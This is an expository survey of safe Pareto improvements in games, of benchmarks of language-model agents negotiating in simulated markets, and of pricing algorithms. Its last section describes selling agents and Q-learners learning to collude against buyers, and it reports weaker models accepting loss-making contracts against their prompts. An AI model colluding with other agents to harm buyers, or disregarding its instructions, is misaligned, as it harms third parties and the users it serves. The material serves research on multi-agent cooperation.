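1. They never use a strictly dominated action, meaning one that earns less than some other action whatever the other players do. Removing such an action therefore does not change how they play.
2. They play equivalent games alike. Two games are equivalent if each player's actions in one match its actions in the other, and its payoffs in one are a positive multiple of its payoffs in the other plus a constant.

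To state the definition, take a game G and remove dominated actions until none are left. Do the same with a new game H. Then H is a safe Pareto improvement on G if the remaining actions match one to one, so that each outcome a in G corresponds to an outcome a′ in H, and for every player i and every remaining outcome,

uᵢ(a′) = mᵢuᵢ(a) + bᵢ, with mᵢ > 0, and
uᵢ(a′) ≥ uᵢ(a),

with a strict gain for at least one player in at least one outcome. There is also a simple kind of improvement, in which everything that could happen in H is at least as good for every player as everything that could happen in G.

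Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, give a more general definition that suits a designer who chooses which game other agents will play. The designer lists assumptions about how the outcomes of different games relate. One game is a safe improvement on another if its outcome is better under every way of playing that fits the assumptions. The designer can then compare two sets of rules for a marketplace without predicting which equilibrium either will produce. But "better" can refer to the designer's own preferences, so a safe improvement may be bad for the agents. It is a safe Pareto improvement only if every agent does at least as well.

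### Chicken with Concede

Sauerberg and Oesterheld's main example adds an action to Chicken. The second driver can now concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second nothing:

| | Second dares | Second swerves | Second concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **First swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

The second driver never concedes by default, because swerving earns it 1 instead of 0 if the first driver dares, and 3 instead of 0 if the first driver swerves. By the first assumption, the drivers therefore play this game like ordinary Chicken. But the total of 8 is the highest in the table, so the drivers would benefit from a way to share it.

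Before playing, they sign an agreement to play a token game. Each driver secretly writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers together. The words have no effect by themselves. The agreement binds the drivers to do the following in the real game:

| What the drivers wrote | What they then do | Final payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both "dare" | Crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve | −2, −2 |
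| First "dare", second "swerve" | Second concedes, first pays it 3 | 5, 3 |
| First "swerve", second "dare" | Second concedes, first pays it 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both "swerve" | Second concedes, first pays it 4 | 4, 4 |

The first row is an average: −9 × 5/12 + 3 × 7/12 = −2. In every row, a driver that would have received v in Chicken now receives

0.5v + 2.5.

The formula moves each driver's default payoff halfway to 5, the most a driver could have got by default, so payoffs of −9, 1, 3 and 5 become −2, 3, 4 and 5. Every payoff below 5 rises, and none falls.

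The token game is also equivalent to Chicken, because a driver with the same beliefs about the other driver makes the same choice in both games. In Chicken, a driver that expects the other to dare with probability q earns 5 − 14q on average by daring and 3 − 2q by swerving, so it dares if q is below one sixth. In the token game, daring earns 5 − 7q on average and swerving earns 4 − q, so the threshold is again one sixth.

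This is why drivers that disagree about Chicken can both accept the token game. A driver that is certain of getting 5 still gets 5, so it loses nothing by signing. A driver that expects a crash with 10% probability and a payoff of 5 otherwise averages 3.6 in Chicken and 4.3 in the token game. If both drivers randomise as in the mixed equilibrium, each driver's average rises from about 2.67 to 3.83. The drivers do not need to share their expectations or agree on them.

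The drivers cannot simply remove the possibility of a crash from the agreement. Suppose they agreed to share the 8 equally when both wrote "dare". Writing "dare" would then earn a driver 4 instead of 3 if the other wrote "dare", and 5 instead of 4 if the other wrote "swerve". Both would therefore write "dare" and get 4, so a driver that expected 5 from ordinary Chicken would refuse to sign.

### Promises that others can check afterwards

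The first token games did not involve payments. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) describes two countries that dispute a newly ice-free sea route. Each can claim the disputed part or the full route, either by sending its navy or by making an announcement. Claiming the full route is dominated because it would cause international outrage, so by default the countries claim only the disputed part. If both make announcements, they share control and each gets 2. If only one sends its navy, that country gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both send their navies, they go to war and each loses 10.

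When both countries claim the full route and only one sends its navy, they get 8 and −1, a higher total than any default outcome. The token game uses lotteries over these outcomes to turn each payoff v into 0.6v + 2. For example, the result (5, 0) becomes (5, 2), which the countries reach by playing (8, −1) with probability two thirds and (−1, 8) with probability one third. Joint control becomes worth 3.2 to each country. The published example lists −5.5 for war, but the formula gives −4, which the countries can reach with an even lottery between war and joint control.

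Everyone can see afterwards whether each country did what the agreement required, so a court or the threat of a lost reputation could enforce it. Cryptography or public randomness can make the lottery verifiable too. A change to a representative's goals is harder to verify, because the others would have to see how the representative makes decisions. That may be possible for some software, but not for a person or a government.

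Sauerberg and Oesterheld study two other promises of this kind. In the first, players agree never to use certain actions. Deciding whether any such agreement is a safe improvement is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for all large games. In the second, players who can credibly reveal what they would have done by default commit to replacing each bad result with a better one. An improvement of this second type exists whenever some inefficient outcome survives the removal of dominated actions.

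### What burning, transfers and outside buyers add

Lotteries alone cannot improve Chicken with Concede. The outcome (1, 5) is already efficient, so it has to stay as it is. The first driver has other payoffs both above and below 1, so the only straight-line rule that keeps 1 fixed and lowers none of them is the one that changes nothing. The first driver must therefore still get −9 where Chicken has a crash, and only an actual crash can produce that payoff. The second driver then gets −9 as well, so its payoffs cannot improve either.

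In their 2026 paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that the ability to burn utility, for example by destroying money, can break such a deadlock. When the original game of Chicken would end in a crash, the drivers could instead crash with probability two thirds and otherwise both swerve, which gives each an expected payoff of −5. The first driver could also burn 4, making the expected payoffs (−9, −5). In the other outcomes, similar lotteries move the second driver's payoff two sevenths of the way to 5. The first driver gains nothing. More generally, in any two-player game where lotteries alone fail, burning utility can help at most one player.

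Transfers do more, because with them only the total payoff matters. They can even help when no player has a dominated action. Suppose the first driver gets 6 instead of 5 for daring when the second swerves. That outcome, (6, 1), then has the highest total. The drivers can turn (1, 5) into (2, 5) by choosing (6, 1) instead and having the first driver pay the second 4. The full improvement changes each of the first driver's payoffs from v to 0.8v + 1.2 and leaves the second driver's payoffs unchanged.

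In ordinary Chicken, where three outcomes share the highest total of 6, neither burning nor transfers help. The drivers can still sell an outsider a security that pays 24 if both write "dare" and nothing otherwise. If both do, they choose an outcome with a total of 6 instead of crashing, pay the holder 24, and settle up so that each is left with −9, the same as after a crash. Daring is therefore as risky as before, and the drivers share the sale price whatever happens. A buyer that expects each driver to dare one time in six would pay up to 24/36, or two thirds. At that price, each driver's average payoff rises from 2.67 to 3, and the buyer breaks even on average.

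The table gives the conditions for two players. "Remaining" outcomes are those left once dominated actions are gone.

| Added ability | When a safe improvement exists |
|---|---|
| Burning utility | No remaining outcome is efficient in the full game, or only one pair of payoffs is, and it includes the best remaining payoff of a player that has other possible payoffs |
| Transfers | No remaining outcome has the full game's highest total, or one player gets the same payoff in all those that do, and this is its best or worst but not its only remaining payoff |
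| Outside buyer | Always, unless all remaining outcomes have the same total and no removed outcome has a higher one |

The last row assumes a buyer that thinks every remaining outcome is possible. The drivers must also make no other commitments before the sale, the buyer must have no influence over them, and the price must stay hidden until they have played. A more practical difficulty is that a driver must be able to pay a sum that hurts it as much as a crash. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume unlimited payments that everyone values equally.

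### How often improvements exist

Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 350,000 two-player games, 50,000 of each size from three to nine actions per player, with every payoff drawn at random between 0 and 1. For each type of commitment, they checked whether a safe improvement existed. They also calculated how much the best one would add to the players' total payoff if every remaining default outcome were equally likely.

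| Type of commitment | Games with an improvement | Games where only one player can gain | Average gain in total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agreed outcome | 7.5% | 0% | 0.044 |
| One agreed outcome, with transfers | 10.1% | 0% | 0.050 |
| Representatives with changed goals | 6.4% | 0% | 0.042 |
| The same, with transfers | 12.1% | 0% | 0.053 |
| Token game | 9.0% | 1.0% | 0.046 |
| Token game with burning | 10.6% | 2.6% | 0.049 |
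| Token game with transfers | 46.3% | 33.0% | 0.151 |

Token games with transfers improve far more games than the other methods, but in 71% of the games they improve, only one player can gain. Both players can gain in about 13% of all games. Also removing actions that some random mixture of other actions always beats raises the share of games improved from 46.3% to 51.6%. Payoffs in real disputes are not independently random, so these percentages are better for comparing methods than for predicting how often a real pair of agents could use one.

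When several improvements exist, choosing among them is a new bargaining problem for the players. With token games and transfers, this arises in 8.4% of all games. In those games, a player that accepts the other's favourite improvement gets on average 9% of the most it could have gained. Under the Nash bargaining solution, a player gets about 62%. Changing representatives' goals without transfers leads to much milder disputes, but it rarely gives the players a choice of improvements. If players who fail to agree on an improvement simply play the original game, that failure is less dangerous than failing to agree in Chicken.

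### Programs that renegotiate

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) ask whether agents would choose an improvement, and which one, without agreeing on it in advance. They use program games, in which each player submits a computer program that reads the other's program before acting. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself makes cooperation an equilibrium.

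AI agents that can read each other's code can still fail to reach a bargain. In DiGiovanni and colleagues' example, two AI assistants schedule a meeting for their users. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first user and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, the meeting does not take place and both users get 0. This can happen because each user might expect the other to submit a program that gives in to a firm demand, and so submit a program that always chooses their own preferred slot.

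A renegotiation program adds a second chance. It works as follows:

1. If the other program does not renegotiate, play the default program, such as "always slot 1".
2. If it does, calculate what the two default programs would do together.
3. If that result is inefficient and both programs propose the same improvement on it, carry out the improvement. Otherwise, do what the defaults would have done.

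DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a player never expects to do worse by wrapping its default program in this way if it is certain that others will not punish it for being willing to renegotiate. Two sides that would otherwise go to war over a territory could use the same method, holding a lottery that gives each side the same chance of winning as the war would have.

But the programs may propose different improvements. If the first proposes slot 1 and the second slot 2, they still have no agreement. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program name a set of acceptable outcomes, and this set can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome from the overlap that is efficient among those available.

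DiGiovanni and colleagues then show that each player is always willing to include certain outcomes. In this example, the worst payoff each user gets in any efficient outcome is 1. The first user can safely include every outcome that gives the second user exactly 1 and the first user at least 1. The second user gets no more from these outcomes than from accepting slot 1, so the offer does not reward it for holding out. The second user can do the same, and the two sets overlap at slot 3, where both get 1. Under their assumptions, renegotiation therefore guarantees each player at least its worst efficient payoff.

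The guarantee limits the users' losses but does not make the outcome efficient. Slot 3 gives each user 1, while a coin toss between the first two slots would give each an average of 2. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players do not always have a reason to go beyond the guaranteed minimum, even if they can renegotiate repeatedly.

The guarantee also requires each player to be certain that the other will not respond to its extra offers by becoming less accommodating. In its research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk raises two doubts about this. First, an agent might bargain harder against any partner that renegotiates at all, without looking at the details of its program. Second, the published program offers the minimum to any partner of the right type, however aggressive, so a partner has little to lose by demanding more. The group thinks making the offer conditional would solve the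 second problem, but has not yet confirmed this formally.

### Would agents play the two games alike?

Everything in Chicken with Concede depends on the assumption that the drivers treat the token game like Chicken. An agent that chooses the best response to fixed beliefs does this by construction. The open question is whether its beliefs stay the same when the game's wording and payoffs change.

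Language models may not play as the improvement assumes. GPT-4o often cooperated in *CoopEval*'s one-shot prisoner's dilemma, even though cooperating is a dominated action. The wording of a game can also change how models play it. A second driver that sometimes conceded in the original game could lose by signing, because the improvement assumes it never concedes.

Agents that learn may reach a different equilibrium when the payoffs change, because a simple gradient learner takes smaller steps when the differences between its payoffs are smaller. In Chicken with Concede, the token game halves these differences for both drivers, so both should learn more slowly but reach the same equilibrium as in the original game. In the uneven version of Chicken, only the first driver's differences shrink. It then learns more slowly relative to the second driver, which could lead the pair to a different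 equilibrium. If the first driver would have earned 6 and now earns 2, the improvement has made it worse off. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's experiments don't show whether this happens, because they involved calculating which improvements exist without having any agents play.

Even if agents play both games alike, they may have better options than playing either game. Oesterheld has described this as a gap in the justification for safe Pareto improvements. For example, the token game is better than playing Chicken by default, but a driver might do better still by publicly committing to dare before anyone discusses tokens. DiGiovanni and colleagues' approach partly closes the gap, since a player can add renegotiation to any default program, however aggressive.

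### Harder demands in advance

A driver that knows it will lose only 2 in a crash, instead of 9, might take a tougher position before the token game begins, much as insured people may take more risks. The equivalence of the two games rules this out for choices made within the game, but not for how a company trains its agent or the reputation the agent builds beforehand. If one side expects the other to become more aggressive, it has a reason to refuse the improvement.

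The Center on Long-Term Risk distinguishes two conditions that might offer reassurance. Participation independence requires an agent to demand the same whether or not its counterpart joins the improvement. Foreknowledge independence requires it to demand what it would have demanded had it known from the start that the counterpart would not join. An agent that demands 60% of a resource from everyone, but would have demanded only 50% had it known that its counterpart would stay out, meets the first condition but not the second. The prospect of an improvement has raised its demand and so made conflict with non-participants more likely. Researchers have not settled which condition agents would insist on.

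### Making the promises binding

The token game in Chicken with Concede needs strong enforcement. When the second driver concedes, it gives up a guaranteed payoff and relies on the first driver to share its 8. If the first driver keeps all 8, the second gets 0, less than it would have earned by swerving.

The outcome where both write "dare" is harder to enforce, because both drivers would then rather cancel the agreement and share the 8 than carry out a lottery that may make them crash. If they expect to cancel it, writing "dare" becomes safe and the token game no longer resembles Chicken. A court that acts only when one side complains would not enforce the lottery. A designer who controls the environment could run it automatically, but would have to be willing to impose a loss that both agents want to avoid.

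Surrogate goals face a similar difficulty. A threatener must believe that the agent cares about the new goal, and the threatener may have private information that makes the original goal a better target. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* suggests making the surrogate goal more attractive to threaten, but this weakens the agent's bargaining position.

Being able to make binding promises also creates dangers. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that agents that can inspect each other's code may find aggressive commitments more attractive, because others will believe them. The group's research agenda describes a case in which two AI systems each lock in a demand for 60% of a resource before seeing what the other has done. An agent could make its demand apply only if the other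 has not made an incompatible one, but it may fear that the other will exploit this by demanding more.

Early commitments can also rule out an improvement before anyone has considered it. For good safety reasons, a developer might forbid an AI to change its own values without human approval, but this would prevent the AI from adopting a surrogate goal when it can't reach a human. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models recommend such commitments. In its informal experience, models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with substantial background material.

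## Language models bargaining in simulated markets

In Chicken, both drivers know every payoff and only have to settle on an outcome, but a buyer and a seller often can't tell which outcomes are efficient because each knows only what its own side wants. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) describes a week in December 2025 when Claude agents bought and sold goods for about seventy people at Anthropic. The agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total. In a real market like this one, it is hard to tell what better deals agents miss. Researchers can calculate this in a simulated market because they set both sides' preferences.

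*From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgenticPay, a set of 160 negotiation tasks covering online shopping, food delivery, ride-hailing and apartment rental. The tasks use real listings with pictures. There are 20 tasks for each of eight market structures, which range from one buyer, one seller and one product to several of each.

A buyer's agent knows the most its user will pay, and a seller's agent knows the least its user will accept. Each also knows how much its user values other terms, such as the length of a lease or the speed of delivery. The agents are prompted to keep these preferences secret. They have 20 rounds to reach a deal. In every round, each agent sends a message with a complete proposed contract, and they have a deal when their contracts match. Before each message, an agent privately writes down its guesses about the other side's price limit and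 tactics, and its own plan.

### Creating value and dividing it

AgenticPay measures both sides' gains in money. For terms that come in amounts, such as months or days, the gains are

buyer: V − p + Σ bₖtₖ
seller: p − C + Σ sₖtₖ.

Here p is the price, V is the buyer's limit and C is the seller's. The amount of term k is tₖ, and one unit of it is worth bₖ to the buyer and sₖ to the seller. Either number can be negative. A term with fixed options, such as a return policy, has a separate value for each option. Adding the two lines gives

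total: V − C + Σ (bₖ + sₖ)tₖ.

The price cancels out of the total, so changing it only moves money from one side to the other. The other terms can change the total whenever the two sides value them differently.

Suppose a tenant would pay up to 1,200 a month for a six-month lease without bills, and the landlord would accept 1,000. Each extra month on the lease, up to six, costs the tenant 5 in lost flexibility and is worth 15 to the landlord. Including the bills is worth 50 to the tenant and costs the landlord 20.

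| Lease | Rent | Tenant's gain | Landlord's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months, no bills | 1,100 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 6 months, no bills | 1,150 | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| 12 months, with bills | 1,100 | 120 | 170 | 290 |
| 12 months, with bills | 1,075 | 145 | 145 | 290 |

Raising the rent from 1,100 to 1,150 only changes how the two sides divide the same 200. Lengthening the lease and including the bills add another 90 that both sides can share. Since the rent can divide the total in any way, only contracts that reach 290 are Pareto-efficient.

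Bargaining over price alone reveals little about efficiency. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had small OpenAI models negotiate the sale of a house that the seller valued at $225,000 and the buyer at $235,000. People typically settled at $230,000, while two of the four models typically settled at $225,000, which left the seller with no gain. Both prices are efficient and differ only in how they divide the $10,000 gain between buyer and seller.

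### How close the models came to the frontier

An AgenticPay deal in round t scores

0.99^(t − 1) × (20 + 80 × 4 × r_b × r_s),

where r_b and r_s are the buyer's and the seller's gains as shares of the highest possible total. A deal scores 100 only if the agents agree at once, reach the highest total and split it equally. Each model played both buyers and sellers.

| Model | All tasks | One buyer, one seller | Larger markets |
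|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 42.3 | 47.3 | 40.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.6 | 36.8 | 35.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 34.8 | 35.3 | 34.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.1 | 30.9 | 23.2 |
| InternVL3-38B | 22.9 | 31.5 | 20.0 |

The models had little trouble agreeing. At most 8.2% of negotiations ran out of time, and the average one lasted three to seven rounds. But their contracts captured only 57% to 67% of the highest possible total, depending on the model. The first lease in the tenant and landlord's table does about as well, capturing 200 of 290, or 69%.

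Claude's deals came within 5 percentage points of the frontier 21.2% of the time, compared with 14.5% for GPT-5.4. Liu and colleagues also counted how many of these near-frontier deals were reasonably fair, meaning that r_b × r_s was at least 0.20. On the frontier itself, this requires each side to get at least about 28% of the total. More of Claude's near-frontier deals were lopsided, so only 8.5% of its deals met both criteria, compared with 8.1% of GPT-5.4's. No model exceeded 8.9%.

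The overall score combines these two failures, so it is not a pure measure of efficiency. In the first round, the first lease in the table would score 58 although it wastes 90, while an efficient lease that gave the tenant 29 and the landlord 261 would score 49.

The average score fell from 36.4 with one buyer and one seller to 30.7 in larger markets. Some of this drop may come from the scoring. In a larger market, the highest possible total is that of the best buyer and seller pair, so two other agents can find the best contract available to them and still lose points. Competition also tends to push the price in one side's favour, and the score penalises uneven splits. Uneven splits don't fully explain the drop, at least for Gemini, because its deals captured 58% of the possible total with one buyer and one seller and 52% in larger markets, counting failed and loss-making deals as zero.

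### Knowing what the other side wants

One explanation for these results is that the models don't work out what the other side values. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues at Salesforce tested this in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), using negotiations over a car. The contract had ten terms, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty, and each side had private weights for them. The researchers gave a ranked list of the other side's priorities to neither agent, one agent or both, and ran 100 trials of each condition. In the table, a gain of 0 means the agent did no better than walking away, and 1 means it got its ideal contract.

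| Who saw the other's priorities | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer and hurt the seller. The model, Qwen3-235B, had understood the information. By the middle of a negotiation, more than 70% of the beliefs informed buyers had expressed about the seller were correct. A belief counted as correct if it named one of the seller's five most important terms and the direction the seller preferred. Informed sellers also formed better beliefs than uninformed ones, though more slowly.

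The agents rarely used this knowledge to trade concessions. A seller that cares little about colour and a lot about delivery should offer the buyer's favourite colour in return for a later delivery date. But when agents moved an offer towards what they thought the other side wanted, their average gain on their own priorities was close to zero or negative. Sellers gave way more than buyers did. When the two sides preferred different car models, interiors, warranties or service plans, buyers got their choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the term. Sellers that gave up their preferred car model or interior got almost the same price as those that didn't.

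Across 123 sales of a sedan, the first price that either agent named strongly predicted the final price, while the weights that the two sides put on price had little effect. The agents seem to have adjusted that first price instead of searching for a better package.

AgenticPay contains similar evidence. When Liu and colleagues removed the private notes about the opponent, Qwen3-VL's score in larger markets fell from 23.2 to 17.5. But replacing the notes with a stronger method that simulates the opponent's replies raised its score only slightly, from 24.5 to 25.9, on a sample of 32 tasks.

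### What private information makes impossible

AgenticPay's frontier shows what a planner who knew both sides' preferences could achieve. Agents that don't know them may fall short even if they reason perfectly. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved this in 1983 for the sale of a single item. In their setting, the buyer and the seller each know only their own value for the item. The two values are independent, vary continuously and have overlapping ranges, so trade is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not. The theorem states that no mechanism can meet all of these conditions:

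- The item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and only then.
- Each side does best to report its value honestly if the other does.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider has to put in money.

Getting a buyer and seller to report their true values costs money. Suppose the buyer values the item at 70 and the seller at 50. If the buyer's price depended on its own report, it would report less than 70 to pay less. To prevent this, the mechanism can charge the buyer 50, the lowest report at which it would still get the item. For the same reason, it can pay the seller 70. Each side then gains 20, but the trade creates only 20 in total, so someone else has to supply the other 20. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other payment rule can achieve the same result without a shortfall on average.

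Without such a subsidy, the two sides exaggerate and lose some trades. For example, a seller might value its item at 40 and know only that the buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Its best fixed price is 70, which earns it 30 with a probability of 30%, or 9 on average. A price of 60 would earn it only 8 on average. At a price of 70, buyers with values between 40 and 70 don't buy, although both sides could have gained from a trade, and a quarter of the possible gains are lost. If both the seller's and the buyer's values are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, even the best mechanism without a subsidy captures only about 84% of the possible gains.

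Some of the loss of value in AgenticPay may therefore be unavoidable, though nobody has calculated how much. The theorem also suggests that a designer could subsidise trades, make participation compulsory or find out the traders' valuations some other way.

### Comparisons with Bayesian agents

A fairer benchmark is what rational agents would achieve with the same private information. Liang and Xu (2026) calculated this benchmark for a supply chain in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. A seller that makes goods for 30 a unit bargains over quantity and total payment with a buyer that resells them for 60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, and a buyer with high demand may pretend demand is low to pay less. The agents have up to ten rounds, and delay reduces their payoffs.

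In this game, the seller's cost is public and trade is always worthwhile, so Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem doesn't apply. Agents in the Bayesian equilibrium update their beliefs correctly and respond optimally. They create essentially all the possible value and agree after 1.25 rounds on average.

The nine language models agreed in 98.9% of negotiations and captured 95.4% of the possible value before any deduction for delay. But they took an average of 2.98 rounds, and after the deduction they captured 66.2%, compared with 96.4% in the equilibrium. Sellers' opening offers caused part of the delay. They averaged 60.5 units, about halfway between the two levels of demand, which suits neither kind of buyer. Liang and Xu treat the deduction for delay as a stress test, since a round between two programs takes seconds and may cost a real company very little.

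The strongest model from each company captured 98.9% of the value on average before accounting for delay, and the weakest captured 91.0%. The weakest models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, although this was against the instructions in their prompts, while the strongest never did. These results look much better than AgenticPay's, but the game is easier because a contract has only two terms and the prompts include the payoff formulas and everything else except the buyer's demand.

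*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also compared language models with people. Groups of three traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. The players took turns proposing trades, nine in all, and could not talk. The researchers calculated the highest total gain that would leave no player worse off than at the start. Bayesian agents, which revised their beliefs about the others' values after every acceptance or refusal, achieved 74% to 80% of that gain, depending on the number of colours. With three colours, GPT-4o achieved 62% and people 59%. Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved 42% to 45% across all versions of the game.

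GPT-4o and the 216 human participants reached similar totals in different ways. People tended to offer one chip for one chip. GPT-4o often offered more chips than it asked for, so other copies of GPT-4o accepted readily, but this left it without the chips for better trades later. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they offered and were often refused. They had the advantage of playing only against each other, so they were right to assume that the others would accept any profitable trade. Both language models date from 2024.

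A model can bargain hard and still reach agreement often. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 price negotiations among five models from 2025. The most successful model opened with extreme demands and then conceded gradually. It had the largest share of the gains and the highest rate of agreement. Buyers that conceded quickly did worst on both measures.

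### Telling the agents more

The simplest change to the rules is to reveal each side's preferences to the other. In the car negotiations, this reduced the average distance between deals and the frontier from 0.084 to 0.053, on the scale where each agent's ideal is 1.

Giving agents more detailed information about the other side can reduce their total gains. Erdogan and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, in a trading game and an auction. They told each agent either how the other side ranked the goods or exactly how much it valued them. In the trading game, two agents swapped two kinds of goods without money. In the auction, three buyers and three sellers each named one price. The highest bid was matched with the lowest asking price, the second-highest with the second-lowest, and so on, and a pair traded only if the bid was at least as high as the asking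 price. The ranking information in the auction was the order of the buyers' values and of the sellers' costs. The table gives total gains as a share of the maximum.

| Game and model | Rankings only | Exact values |
|---|---|---|
| Trade, GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Trade, GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Trade, Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Trade, GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Auction, GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
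| Auction, Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction, Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

In the trading game, some models used exact values to take a larger share. Suppose Ann has two apples and Bob has two pears. To Ann, an apple is worth 1 and a pear 3; to Bob, an apple is worth 4 and a pear 1. If they swap everything, Ann gains 4 and Bob gains 6. If Ann knows Bob's values, she can offer one apple for both pears. She gains 5 and Bob gains 2, so he still has a reason to accept, but the total gain falls from 10 to 7. If they can swap only whole fruits, this outcome is also Pareto-efficient. A lower total in this game therefore doesn't always mean the agents missed a Pareto improvement.

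In the auction, a buyer who values an item at 80 and a seller with a cost of 40 could both gain from trading. But if each knows the other's limit, the buyer may bid 50 and the seller ask 70, and they don't trade. Their bargaining problem is much like the one in the game of Chicken, even though neither has private information left.

Exact values became more useful as the trades grew more complicated. With ten kinds of goods instead of two, they helped all ten models make better proposals and raised total gains for nine. GPT-5.1's total rose from 63.8% to 80.4%.

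### Other changes to the rules

Longer conversations can partly replace disclosure. In the trading game, going from two messages to twelve raised GPT-5.1's total by 30.6 percentage points when agents knew only their own values, but by only 2.8 points when they knew everything. In the supply-chain game, agents that could exchange only numbers agreed in 96.4% of negotiations and captured 92.8% of the value, both about 2.5 points lower than for agents that could converse.

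Cosentino and colleagues had the agents plan their trades by stating, before each offer, what they would give up and what they wanted in return. This did not bring the deals closer to the Pareto frontier, and among agents that knew each other's priorities, the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 20%. The individual proposals made sense, but the agents did not build on each other's proposals.

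Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, replaced free conversation with a fixed protocol of alternating offers. The agreement rate rose from about 97% and 93% for the two models they tested to 100% for both. Checking each message against the protocol before delivery made the outcomes less variable. They also ran an auction in which honest bidding is always the best strategy. One model bid its true value in all 30 trials and the other did so in only one, although the item always went to the bidder that valued it most. Designers therefore can't assume that a model will bid honestly whenever that is its best strategy.

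Erdogan and colleagues also tested a mediator that proposed the trade with the highest total gain, which the agents could accept or refuse. When the mediator had exact values, the results were nearly optimal, even in markets where agents with the same information did worse by bargaining directly. A real mediator would have to get those values from the agents, and an agent would have a reason to lie if it expected its answer to affect its share.

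## Selling agents that collude against buyers

In a market, agents that cooperate well can leave everyone else worse off. Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs nothing to make, and the price is 12 minus the total number of units they put on sale. This is a Cournot market, in which sellers choose quantities and the total determines the price. The table shows what each seller earns by making 3 or 4 units, and what buyers gain, which is the most they would have paid minus what they paid.

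| Units made | First seller | Second seller | Buyers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 16 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| 4 and 3 | 20 | 15 | 24.5 | 59.5 |
| 3 and 3 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 54 |

The sellers face a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns more by making 4 units than by making 3, whatever the other does, so competing sellers earn 16 each, although both would earn 18 if they made 3. Cutting output to 3 units each is a Pareto improvement for the sellers, but it raises the price from 4 to 6, costs the buyers 14 and lowers total welfare from 64 to 54. Repetition, mediators and contracts could all help the sellers make this cut.

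Collusion is cooperation among agents that harms people or agents outside the group, in this case buyers. Hammond and colleagues treat markets as the standard case because in markets "efficiency results from competition, not cooperation". They add that agents may learn to collude without their developers intending it.

### Whose payoffs count

Simply adding the buyers to the group leaves collusion Pareto-efficient. The two sellers can never earn more than 36 between them, so any change from 3 units each leaves at least one of them worse off. Competition is also Pareto-efficient, since higher output would hurt at least one seller and lower output would hurt the buyers. We can rank the two outcomes by social welfare if it includes the buyers' gain. Welfare peaks at 72, when the sellers make 12 units and earn nothing because the price falls to 0.

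Collusion is no longer efficient if the buyers can pay the sellers to produce more. The buyers could pay each seller 3 to make 4 units instead of 3, which would leave each seller with 19 and the buyers with 26, more than any of them get under collusion.

### Pricing algorithms that learn to collude

Sellers used pricing software well before language models existed. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that a third of Amazon's largest third-party sellers used pricing algorithms by 2015, and summarizes the early evidence on their effects. In simulations that Calvano and colleagues published in 2020, Q-learning algorithms kept prices high by rewarding high prices and punishing price cuts. Machine-learning pricing tools spread among German petrol stations after 2017, and profit margins rose only where several competing stations used them.

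The paper's proof shows how Q-learners can get from mutual defection to cooperation. Its two agents remember the last round and share one table of estimated values, so they always learn the same thing. The table starts with optimistic estimates for cooperating. While both defect, their estimate for defecting falls to the actual value of mutual defection, which is lower than the optimistic estimate, so both try cooperating. At first they defect again right after cooperating, but the estimate for doing that falls too. They end up playing Pavlov, a strategy that cooperates after both agents have made the same choice and defects after they have made different ones.

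Pavlov punishes a cheat for only one round. It is stable if the weight on the next round's payoff, γ, satisfies

γ > (gain from cheating) / (loss from one round of punishment).

In the two-seller market, the right-hand side is (20 − 18)/(18 − 16) = 1. Since γ is always below 1, the theorem doesn't apply to this market. Sellers could still keep the price at 6 by retaliating permanently after any defection, but the proof doesn't show that agents would learn this strategy. Rival firms are also unlikely to share a table of values.

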